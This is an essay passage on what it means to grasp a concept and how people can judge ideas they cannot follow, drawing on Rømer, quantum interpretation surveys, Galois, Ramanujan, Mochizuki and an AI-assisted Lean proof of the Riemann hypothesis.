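If Rømer were taught relativity, he might say that he had been wrong about simultaneity, and he would sound like the man who learns that he was wrong about arthritis. But that man had always meant to use the word as doctors do, whereas Rømer could not have meant to use his words as Einstein would.

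Rømer's idea of the speed of light seems better described as a partial grasp, because he was timing something real and could be wrong about it. For simultaneity, the choice of description looks more like a matter of convention. Under either description, Rømer could not have stated Einstein's doubt and would have needed the same lessons to understand it.

The choice affects how to describe future knowledge. If Frege is right, people today may already have many of the concepts that people will use in 2400, but grasp them badly. On the rival view, people today don't have those concepts. Two people could therefore agree about everything Rømer could and could not do, but disagree about whether later knowledge will need new concepts. It matters more whether people today can state the later ideas using their concepts as they now grasp them.

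### A theory that physicists use and disagree about

Physicists today use quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and smaller things, very well without agreeing on what it means. They describe a particle by its wavefunction, a mathematical expression from which they calculate the probability of each possible result of a measurement. In 2025 the journal *Nature* ran a survey asking what researchers thought lay behind the mathematics. It emailed more than 15,000 researchers whose recent papers involved quantum mechanics and invited people at a centenary meeting to respond. More than 1,100 replied. The table gives some of their favourite interpretations, as reported in Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*.

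| Interpretation | Share | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 36% | A particle has no definite properties until someone measures them |
| Epistemic | 17% | The theory describes information, not reality |
| Many worlds | 15% | Every possible result happens, each in its own branch of the universe |
| Bohmian mechanics | 7% | Particles always have definite paths, which a wave guides |
| Spontaneous collapse | 4% | The wavefunction sometimes settles on one state by itself |

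Of the respondents, 36 per cent said the wavefunction represents something real, 47 per cent said it is just a useful tool, and 8 per cent said it describes subjective beliefs about results. Forty-five per cent said there is a boundary between the quantum world and the everyday one, and the same share said there is not. Only 24 per cent thought their favourite interpretation was correct. The others considered it adequate, or useful in some circumstances.

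People who chose the same interpretation of quantum mechanics did not always mean the same thing by it. Of those who favoured Copenhagen, 29 per cent said that the wavefunction is real and 63 per cent that it is only information. The physicist Renato Renner took such inconsistencies as a sign that many researchers use the theory without thinking hard about what it means, and added that there is nothing wrong with that.

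Fewer than one in ten of the people *Nature* contacted replied, and those who did may care more about these questions than their colleagues do. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but there is little doubt about the disagreement. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) reports varied views at every career stage, so the disagreement is not generational.

Physicists do well on the first two tests of grasp. They can tell without calculating that squeezing an electron into a smaller space will raise its energy. They can also say what would happen if conditions changed. For example, electrons that pass through two slits build up a striped pattern on a screen, as waves would, and physicists know that putting a detector at one slit changes the pattern. They do less well on the third test. They can explain why older theories fail, but the interpretations of quantum mechanics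 all make broadly the same predictions, so supporters of one can rarely point to an experiment that counts against the others.

Physicists don't even agree about which questions make sense. When asked whether an unobserved electron goes through both slits, 31 per cent said yes, 14 per cent said no, and 48 per cent said the question was meaningless. If the last group is right, the question is like the one about yellow bile, and physicists who can't answer it aren't missing anything. The physicist Anton Zeilinger, who thinks that quantum states describe information, said at the centenary meeting that "there is no quantum world". On a view like his, people may already grasp quantum mechanics quite well and need to give up the demand for a picture. If he is wrong, they are missing something important. So physicists disagree about both how much is left to grasp and what it is.

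### Questions that nobody has asked yet

People can often tell at the time that they have *not* fully grasped an idea. Physicists who disliked the partly dragged ether knew that something was wrong long before 1905, and three quarters of those who answered *Nature*'s survey expect a more complete theory to replace quantum mechanics. It is much harder to tell that an idea is fully grasped. In 1850 the rule that speeds add seemed to need no explanation. A good physicist could have derived its consequences, answered questions about trains and boats, and explained why anyone who rejected it was confused. Any examiner would have passed him, because they both assumed that everyone agrees on which events are simultaneous.

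Later generations can ask questions that earlier ones could not. Physicists in 1935 wondered whether particles have definite properties before anyone measures them, but nobody knew how an experiment could help settle it. In the 1960s John Bell worked out what to measure. A physicist who had answered every question of 1935 perfectly would still have had no answer to Bell's question. Experiments on linked pairs of particles have since ruled out any account in which particles have definite properties before measurement and are influenced only by their immediate surroundings.

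Heck (2026) argues in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that scientific explanations are always incomplete, because completely understanding anything would require knowing every cause and condition involved. He recommends that scientists treat their explanations as provisional and look for tests that could show them wrong. This is good advice, but it might suggest that only nature's complexity makes full grasp impossible, even though some ideas are very simple and were invented by people.

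Noughts and crosses is about as simple as an idea can get. It has only 5,478 possible positions, and a patient person could learn the best move in every one of them. She would seem to grasp the game completely. But consider another game, in which two players take turns to pick a number from 1 to 9, without repeats, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. Arrange the numbers like this:

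| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other set of three different numbers from 1 to 9 does. The second game is therefore equivalent to noughts and crosses. The expert knew every position but may never have suspected this. She had answered every question about how to play, but not what else has the same structure, and nobody can list in advance everything someone might compare the game to.

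People in any period cannot establish that they have fully grasped an idea. They can establish that someone grasps it well enough to answer a particular set of questions, which is usually what teachers and employers want to know. They can also compare how much two people grasp. Einstein could answer Rømer's questions about the delay of light and others that Rømer could not have asked, so he grasped more about light, even if nobody could ever grasp everything about it. Sometimes each person can answer questions the other can't. A modern physicist knows far more about polarization than Biot did, but she may be unable to say how many rays he would have counted in a beam, or why he wanted to know.

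## How should people judge an idea they cannot follow?

Mathematicians sometimes receive letters from strangers who say they have solved a famous problem. Most of these letters are confused, and the recipients often can't follow them. But a recipient may also be unable to follow a letter because it uses concepts that only its writer has.

Suppose an editor receives 10,000 manuscripts. Of these, 100 contain a sound new idea and the rest are confused, and she cannot follow 80 per cent of either kind. She therefore has 80 sound manuscripts and 7,920 confused ones that she cannot follow. One in a hundred of these is sound, the same proportion as among all the manuscripts, so failing to follow a manuscript gives her no evidence about whether it is sound. She needs a test that she can apply before she understands an idea, and that sound ideas pass more often than confused ones.

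### A dispute about inscrutable ideas

Members of internet forums about rational thinking argued over this problem after some of them defended what they called meta-rationality. Roughly, a meta-rationalist uses different ways of understanding the world for different purposes and doesn't expect any one of them to be the correct one. Supporters admitted they struggled to explain this to people who didn't already think that way.

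One participant argued that outsiders should expect trouble following a fundamentally new kind of understanding, because it would not be fundamentally new if people could fully convey it to those who lack it. A school pupil who dismissed every idea they couldn't follow would have to dismiss doctoral mathematics. On this view, supporters of a new idea are inviting outsiders to learn it rather than asking them to take it on faith.

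A critic replied that every idea is incoherent, comprehensible or infinitely complex. Mathematicians can reduce anything they know to trivial steps, even if this takes hundreds of extra pages. Someone may have a brilliant idea before they can explain it, but they still have to break it down afterwards. Other critics suspected that inscrutability protects bad ideas, because nobody can refute a position they can't pin down, and supporters can dismiss any objector as not advanced enough. Anyone could also claim to have reached an even higher level, which the meta-rationalists could not assess.

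Much of this disagreement disappears once both sides say when the learner is supposed to understand. The pupil who can't follow doctoral mathematics today may follow it after ten years of lessons made up of simple steps, because she acquires new concepts along the way. The supporters are wrong that a fundamentally new idea *has* to be hard to convey, since a lamp in a railway carriage is enough to introduce the relativity of simultaneity. The critics are right that an idea is no more likely to be true because it is hard to understand, but they also assume that someone who has broken an idea down into simple steps will understand it, which is doubtful.

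One critic suggested testing whether opponents of meta-rationality could imitate its supporters well enough to pass as one of them. Opponents who could do this would presumably understand it. A supporter answered that only other supporters could judge the imitation, and that anyone who succeeded would count as a meta-rationalist. This test is useless to outsiders, who can't tell people who share an insight from people who have learned to talk alike. Another participant more usefully asked for the name of a meta-rationalist and a list of what that person had achieved.

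### Galois and his referees

In January 1831 Évariste Galois, who was 19, sent the Paris Academy of Sciences a memoir about solving equations by radicals. Solving an equation by radicals means finding its solutions with a formula that uses only arithmetic and square roots, cube roots and so on, like the quadratic formula. The referees, Siméon Denis Poisson and Sylvestre Lacroix, reported in July that they had tried hard to understand his proof, but that it was not clear or complete enough for them to judge. They suggested waiting until he had published his whole theory.

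Other mathematicians had studied rearrangements of an equation's roots. Galois assigned each equation a particular collection of these rearrangements, which he called its group, and used the group to determine whether a formula in radicals solves the equation. The group was a new concept, but one of his main results can be stated without it. Suppose an equation's degree (its highest power) is a prime number, and the equation cannot be broken into simpler ones with rational coefficients. It can be solved by radicals only if any two of its roots are enough to calculate all the others by arithmetic.

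The equation x⁵ = 2 passes this test. Dividing one root by another gives a number q whose fifth power is 1. If r is either of those two roots, the five roots are r, rq, rq², rq³ and rq⁴.

The equation x⁵ − 4x + 2 = 0 fails this test. The left-hand side is negative at −2, positive at −1, negative at 1 and positive at 2, so there are at least three real roots, and calculus shows that there are no more. The other two roots are complex numbers, which involve the square root of a negative number. Arithmetic on two real roots produces only real numbers, so it cannot give the complex roots, and no formula in radicals exists.

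The referees, Poisson and Lacroix, complained that the test depended on the roots, which are what a person solving an equation is trying to find. The second example partly answers this objection, because it requires only a rough idea of where the roots are. But the referees could not confirm the theorem by trying examples, since nobody can try every possible formula. Their verdict seems fair given the text they had, since they said they couldn't judge the proof and didn't claim it was wrong.

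Galois died after a duel in 1832. Joseph Liouville later studied his papers, concluded that the proof was correct and published the memoir in 1846.

### Ramanujan's letters

In January 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras, sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy about 120 results with hardly any proofs. In a second letter he wrote that, under his theory, 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + … = −1/12, and joked that Hardy would recommend the lunatic asylum. A professor in London had already seen this equation and concluded that Ramanujan did not understand infinite series.

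As an ordinary sum the equation is absurd, but it is correct for another meaning of "sum". The zeta function is defined by:

ζ(s) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …

The series 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … has a finite sum when s is greater than 1, and mathematicians have a standard way to extend the resulting function to other values of s. At s = −1 the series would read 1 + 2 + 3 + …, and the extended function equals −1/12. A reader who saw only the equation 1 + 2 + 3 + … = −1/12 could not have told whether Ramanujan had rediscovered this idea or made a beginner's mistake.

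Other results were easier to test. Hardy said that formulas like this one, from the first letter, defeated him completely:

1 / (1 + e^(−2π) / (1 + e^(−4π) / (1 + …))) = (√((5 + √5)/2) − (1 + √5)/2) × e^(2π/5)

Hardy had never seen anything like the equation, but anybody with a table of logarithms can work out both sides and find that each begins 0.99813604. A confused writer would be very unlikely to produce one such agreement, let alone several. Hardy also recognised some of Ramanujan's results and proved others, so he had good reason to take the rest seriously, and he brought Ramanujan to Cambridge.

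But Ramanujan was wrong about some things, including how accurately his formulas counted the prime numbers. Hardy later explained that Ramanujan's theory of primes was roughly what would be true if the zeta function had no complex zeros, but it has infinitely many. So even an excellent record on checkable results does not guarantee that unchecked results are correct.

### A proof that experts still dispute

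In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a respected number theorist at Kyoto University, posted four papers totalling more than 500 pages. He set out what he called inter-universal Teichmüller theory and used it in a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, which concerns whole numbers with no common factor that satisfy a + b = c, such as 3 + 125 = 128. The different primes that divide these three numbers are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30. Usually c is smaller than this product, but here it is larger. For any fixed power above 1, such as 1.1, the conjecture is that c exceeds the product raised to that power in only finitely many cases.

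A schoolchild can understand this statement, but the papers introduced so much new vocabulary that most number theorists could not understand much of them. A small group, many with ties to Mochizuki, learned the theory and accepted the proof.

In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture with him. They concluded that the proof breaks down at Corollary 3.12 in the third paper. Mochizuki compares quantities measured in different copies of the same number system. Scholze and Stix argued that if one keeps track of how the copies match up, he no longer gets the inequality he needs. Similarly, if someone changes pounds into euros and back at a fixed rate and seems to have made a profit, they have probably lost track of a conversion.

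Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory and simplified it by treating copies as identical, when the argument depends on keeping them distinct. A journal published the papers in 2021. Mochizuki was its chief editor but took no part in the decision. Publication persuaded few of the doubters.

A computer could help settle the matter. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a writer has to state every definition and step exactly enough for a program to check, so nobody could leave it unclear which copies are identical. Mochizuki welcomed this approach in 2025, but by the end of that year nobody had completed a formal version of the disputed corollary. A successful version would show that the proof works. A failed attempt would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the translators might have misunderstood Mochizuki, as he says Scholze and Stix did.

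### What can an outsider check?

Hardy could check many of Ramanujan's results in terms he already understood, and such checking is probably the best test available to an outsider. Suppose the editor with 10,000 manuscripts finds that 90 per cent of the sound ones contain surprising results that she can check and that prove correct, compared with 1 per cent of the confused ones. Of the manuscripts that baffled her, 72 sound ones and about 79 confused ones pass, so nearly half of those that pass are sound, compared with one in a hundred before the test.

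Examples can mislead even experts. A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below a given number, and its estimates were slightly too high in every table of primes that existed in 1914. That year, J. E. Littlewood proved that the estimate switches between too high and too low infinitely often as the numbers grow.

Outside mathematics, people can ask whether an idea solves a problem that they and its supporters both care about. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) points out that Mayan astronomers predicted eclipses very well from repeating cycles, without understanding gravity. Some weather programs now make accurate forecasts from past data without explicit equations for the atmosphere. Such success shows that a method gets something right, but not that its supporters can correctly explain why it works. For example, Fresnel's formula for the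 speed of light in moving water was accurate, although he derived it from a theory of the ether that physicists later abandoned.

It is also a good sign when other people learn the idea without its inventor's help. Liouville is an almost ideal case, because he worked from Galois's papers years after Galois had died. Mochizuki's supporters are weaker evidence, since many of them learned the theory from him or his close colleagues, and people who learn from one teacher may come to share an illusion of understanding. But a difficult theory may need a teacher at first, so a lack of independent learners counts against it more as the years pass.

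Scholze and Stix could point to one corollary they disputed in Mochizuki's papers, which suggests that the papers have definite content, whether or not they are correct. Critics of an empty theory tend to complain about all of it, because it contains no claim definite enough to contradict. Other experts can also focus on the disputed step and form a view without mastering everything else.

### Checking a proof without understanding it

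In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Other mathematicians could follow the proof and accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake. People can therefore follow a proof without noticing that it is wrong.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered one with as few countries as possible. This map can't contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, someone could remove that country, colour the smaller map with four colours, then put the country back and give it a colour that none of its neighbours has.

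Appel and Haken used more elaborate versions of this argument. *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* (Asvin G., 2026) describes how they listed 1,482 arrangements of countries and showed that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then spent over a thousand hours showing that it could not contain any of them, so no such map exists. Many mathematicians trusted the computer and grudgingly accepted the proof, but disliked that nobody could survey its main step. In 1997 another team cut the list to 633, which was still far too many for people to survey comfortably.

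People understood the strategy of this proof, and each case used familiar ideas, but the proof was too long for them to go through all the cases themselves.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a harder case. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and it is about where the zeta function equals zero. Each relevant zero adds a wave to the count of the primes, and the wave's height grows roughly like x^β as x increases, where β is the real part of the zero. Riemann proposed that β is always ½. When x is a trillion, x^½ is a million, whereas x^0.6 is about 16 million. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) says more simply that the primes never stray too far from the pattern people expect on average.

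On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI system. It was 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. Experts usually need months to check a proof of this importance, but Lean's community certified this one the next day.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes the checks on Alpöge's files. Experts had already examined the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the files without errors, and two tools confirmed that the files proved exactly the statement in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming that ordinary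 set theory is sound.

The number theorist Michael Rubinstein also ran the checks at the University of Waterloo. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled, and that an independent checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and results the theorems depend on.

The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that no mathematician could confirm "with full certainty" that the proof was correct. This standard is too high because human referees have never met it either, as Kempe's proof shows. Several independent programs that check every step are much less likely to miss a mistake than a few tired experts.

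On the same day, a blog announced a rival proof, written by another mathematician and under 1,000 pages long. Experts could read it but could not simply run it through a checker. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) doubted it largely because of rumours about earlier claims, and told readers to take those rumours with "a massive grain of salt". Experts had to rely on reputation to judge this proof, whereas they could check the other without knowing anything about Alpöge or Claude.

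### How far do people follow the Riemann proof?

The Association's stronger complaint was that no human could reasonably claim to understand the proof. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who said a few days after the release that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". In *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Landymore (2026) called the proof basically incomprehensible. He also reported that Alpöge was joking when he said a written version would fill more than 250,000 pages; the real figure was about 60,000.

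These descriptions are fair to the Lean files, but people could soon follow the outline. A reading guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into three parts:

1. A long argument in number theory sets a ceiling on certain sums over the primes. The sums grow hardly faster than √x throughout some ranges, such as from 10,000 to a million, and there are always further ranges like this to be found.
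2. If some zero had a real part above ½, its wave would eventually break through the ceiling within one of these ranges, so no such zero exists.
3. The zeros come in pairs, placed symmetrically on either side of ½. If there are none above ½, there are none below it either.

Number theorists are familiar with the kind of reasoning in the last two parts, but the difficulty is in the first. Within two days of the release, Rubinstein had used several AI systems to write a 265-page draft guide in the style of ordinary number theory. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to thirteen further statements that it leaves unproved. The Lean files prove the inequality, so its truth is not in doubt, but the guide does not yet explain why it holds.

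Alpöge traces the argument to Sergei Stepanov's proof of a version of the hypothesis that replaces whole numbers with polynomials. Stepanov used functions with repeated zeros at the same point, as (x − 1)³ has at 1. Mathematicians can detect these repetitions by differentiating, since each derivative removes one, but they can't differentiate a whole number. The new proof imitates the repetitions with theta lifts, an established way of turning one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over the primes up to x, it uses a chain of about √x lifts, so a sum up to a million takes about a thousand. Alpöge had steered the work towards this setting, but Claude suggested the length of the chain, which astonished him.

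It is not yet clear whether people need new concepts to follow the Riemann proof. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador recalls that the mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, reports that mathematicians have so far found no new type of mathematics in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities, however, refer to the "new ideas" in it.

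These two remarks are compatible. Theta lifts and the proof's other main tools already existed, and only the way the proof combines them seems new. If so, a number theorist who can't yet follow the proof has the concepts she needs, or can learn them from existing books, unlike Rømer with simultaneity. She mainly needs time and a better explanation. This judgement comes after only two weeks, and mathematicians may eventually decide that the long chains deserve a concept of their own, as they did with Galois's groups.

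People are also making quick progress. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the proof in about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. They also posted a 300,000-line edition that is easier to read. Much of the original length was evidently unnecessary, and Alpöge expects the proof to be simplified further. According to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear a talk about the proof.

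Another unreadable proof from 2026 turned out to contain a familiar idea. An AI model at Anthropic found faster methods for several standard computing problems, including whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Josh Alman rewrote the proof to make it readable, removing parts that the model had needlessly reinvented. Williams recognised the central approach because she and a student had tried it a few years earlier, but had not found the right case to apply it to.

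### Why people need concepts more than computers do

Asvin G. suggests why a correct proof can be hard to understand. People calculate slowly and can keep only a few things in mind, so they invent concepts to reduce the calculation. A faster mind could manage with fewer concepts and longer calculations.

The city of Königsberg had seven bridges connecting four pieces of land, and people wondered whether anyone could cross each bridge exactly once in a single walk. A computer could try all 5,040 orders of the seven bridges in an instant and report that none works. Leonhard Euler noticed that each time a walker passes through a piece of land, she uses two bridges, one to arrive and one to leave. So only the places where she starts and finishes can have an odd number of bridges. All four places in Königsberg had an odd number, so the walk was impossible.

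Euler's idea also works for a city with twenty bridges, where there are more than two quintillion orders to try. Someone who had only the computer's report about Königsberg would know that the walk there was impossible, but not why, and couldn't use the report to solve the problem for any other city.

Before there was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Asvin G. imagined a correct 10,000-page Lean proof of it that contained no reusable ideas. He thought such a proof would be enough if mathematics is about finding out which statements are true, but not if it is about understanding. The actual proof was much longer than the one he imagined but seems richer in ideas, so his fear has probably not come true in this case.

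Alpöge's files do count against the view of the critic in the forum dispute, who thought that mathematicians make things comprehensible by reducing them to trivial steps. The files contain only steps simple enough for a computer to check, yet people couldn't understand the proof by reading them. To grasp a proof, a person has to see which few steps matter and why they were worth trying. That usually means grouping the small steps into larger ones, and a good concept often makes the grouping possible.

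People worry that mathematicians will now collect certified results faster than they can understand them. This does little harm when mathematicians only need to know that a result is true. Yates notes that they had proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…", and all of these are now established, whether or not anyone understands the proof of the hypothesis. But people can't adapt a method they don't understand to a new problem, or notice when it would prove a better result.

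According to McBurnett, Tao argued in the summer of 2026 that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for what he calls "proof digestion", which includes explaining a result and finding its "right proof rather than its first proof". Persiflage similarly tells students that understanding is the goal. Their advice seems sensible, and a good precedent is Galois's memoir, which later mathematicians spent decades turning into something they could teach. But digestion can also stall. Twenty-one years after the first proof of the four colour theorem, the best version still had 633 cases.

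### When the conclusion needs new concepts too

Lean could settle the Riemann hypothesis because people already understood the hypothesis. Before anyone ran a checker, experts had agreed that the statement in Mathlib meant what Riemann meant. They had to rely on their own understanding for that judgment, because no program can make it for them.

Both the conclusion and the proof of a future theorem might use concepts that nobody has yet. Lean could still check the proof, because the definitions would have to build each new concept from simpler parts. People could then be sure that the theorem follows from the definitions without knowing what it is about or why it matters. To learn more, they could look for consequences that they do understand, as Hardy did.

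Shalyt and colleagues raise a similar problem for physics. AI systems might one day make discoveries in a new kind of mathematics that they can pass on to each other but not explain to people, who would then find it hard to recognise that a discovery had occurred. They suggest measuring how much a new theory compresses, meaning how many separate facts it can replace with a shorter description. This might work, since a person can compare the lengths of two descriptions without understanding either. But a short description is not always useful, and Shalyt and colleagues still want theories that people can interpret and test.

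People may also be able to experiment on something before they can say what it is. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) proposes looking inside language models for patterns of activity that represent distinctions no human concept captures. Researchers could find out where such a pattern occurs, strengthen or weaken it, and record how the model's behaviour changes. No one yet knows whether trained models contain such patterns. If researchers found one they could not describe, they might just not have tried the right description yet. Hardy might have missed the right description of Ramanujan's −1/12 in the same way if he had given up on it.
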